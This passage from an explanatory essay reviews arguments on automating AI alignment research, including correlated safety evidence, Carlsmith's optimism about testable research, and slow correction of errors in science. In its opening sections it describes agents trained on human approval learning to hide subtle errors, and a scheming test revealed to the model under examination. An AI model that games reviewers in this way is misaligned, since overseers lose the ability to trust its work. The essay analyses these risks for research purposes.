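The tasks in the first premise have no clear standard of success, and human judgment about them is flawed in consistent ways. Deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behavior in a new situation is one of these tasks, while checking a proof or a piece of code is not. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has more of these hard-to-judge tasks than research on making AI more capable, where a company can usually measure what it wants.

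The second premise follows from how developers train agents. If people reward research that seems right to them, an agent learns to avoid mistakes they would catch. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 and miss 26. If further training removes 70 of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones, reviewers find only 11. The work seems much better to them, but they still miss 19 errors.

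The training in this example reduced the number of errors that got through. But reviewers may relax when they see an 85% drop in the errors they find, even though the number they miss has fallen by only 27%. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under examination that it was being tested.

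They illustrate correlation with ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is safe, that all rest on the same theory of how language models behave. Suppose the chance that the model is dangerous starts at 50%, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the odds to 1 in 1,024, or a chance of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance, even after all ten papers, that the shared theory is false and the papers are worthless. The chance that the model is dangerous is then

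0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%.

The true risk is about fifty times the estimate, although nobody made a mistake in the experiments. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave the risk at 5% but make the evidence look overwhelming. A single good test of the theory would be more useful than all of them.

Human researchers share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains the same kinds of error. They expect automation to make the problem worse, because copies of one model are more alike than a group of people and agents can produce far more papers than anyone can read closely. The results on planted errors support the concern about correlation, at least for detecting errors. The evidence that AI mistakes are hard to notice is weaker. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, human experts and AI reviewers both saw the main problems easily.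 Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are easy to catch, so their argument is mostly a forecast.

### Research that people can test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* because he thinks people can check much of the work. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. For the first, they only have to see whether a number goes up, as in Anthropic's experiment with the ten faults. For the second, which he calls normal science, they can run further experiments, test predictions or check a proof. For the third, conceptual research, they can only think and argue about it, as in philosophy or forecasts of the distant future.

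Carlsmith considers much alignment research normal science. Researchers can look inside a model, change it and repeat an experiment at computer speed, which a biologist studying living animals can't do. He therefore expects this work to be about as easy to automate as other experimental science, which companies have strong commercial reasons to automate.

He also builds on Jan Leike's 2022 proposal that people only need to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human researchers. That AI can then help them align a superintelligence. Building it should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and its work should be easier to check than work far beyond human ability. Leike's optimism about improving safeguards from one model to the next depends on a similar series of small steps.

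Carlsmith doesn't think testable research is enough for the whole task. He regards a safety case as at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgment about risk. Bowkis and colleagues see the main danger in the same step. Carlsmith differs from them more on what automated experiments can do to make that judgment reliable.

Carlsmith suggests practicing on questions with known answers. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and measure which kinds of AI assistance help. If agents ran the experiments, researchers could try many methods. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise, in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another looks for them. But they doubt that success on these tasks would prove that a method works where nobody knows the answer. The audits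 with planted faults have a similar limitation.

The work of Kirgis and colleagues partly supports each side. Their agents failed at research that Carlsmith would mostly call normal science, so even the testable part is not yet automated. But people could recognize the failure. Carlsmith's plan depends on this, because developers can train agents to do better only if someone can tell good work from bad.

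### Which stages get faster

At present, AI mainly speeds up the early stages of correction.

| Stage | What AI speeds up now | How AI may slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finding wrong formulas, numbers and citations | False alarms that experts have to sort |
| Demonstration | Rerunning code and experiments | Weak tests that seem to refute true claims |
| Acceptance | Little so far, apart from quicker repeat tests | More papers than researchers can read and discuss |
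| Uptake | Retraining a model when a trusted benchmark exists | More corrections than editors and engineers can handle |

Finding an error in a mathematics paper does not always lead to a public correction. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen papers in his areas of research. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in a proof that he and his colleagues had published in 2023. But he says that mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public, so the papers stay as they are and only people in the area know what is wrong with them.

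Biomedical journals have been slow to act on errors that software can find in bulk. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports on a search of 2.5 million papers that found nearly 3,000 with references to work that doesn't exist. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of these papers, and never because of the false references. Many of the papers were recent, so journals may still act on some.

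AI probably also helped create that problem. The rate of invented references was more than twelve times as high in 2025 as in 2023. Nguyen and colleagues describe a "review death spiral" that could follow when AI makes papers easier to write. Reviewers get too many submissions and judge them less accurately, so acceptance depends more on luck. Researchers with weak papers then have more reason to submit them, which adds to the reviewers' load. Better AI reviewing could stop the spiral, but only if it distinguishes good papers from bad ones. When Nguyen and colleagues let the public use one of their systems, users complained most often about false alarms and trivial criticisms.

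More errors can easily outweigh faster correction. In the ten-year example, AI cut the lag by 38%. If AI also tripled the number of new errors each year, the number of uncorrected errors would eventually rise by about 86%.

People can shorten the human part of the lag, H, which faster machines can't reduce. Cutting H from six years to three would reduce the lag in that example from 6.2 years to 3.2. One way to cut H is to agree in advance which result would trigger a decision, as Ana and Ben's employer could. AI agents could then help to run the tests.
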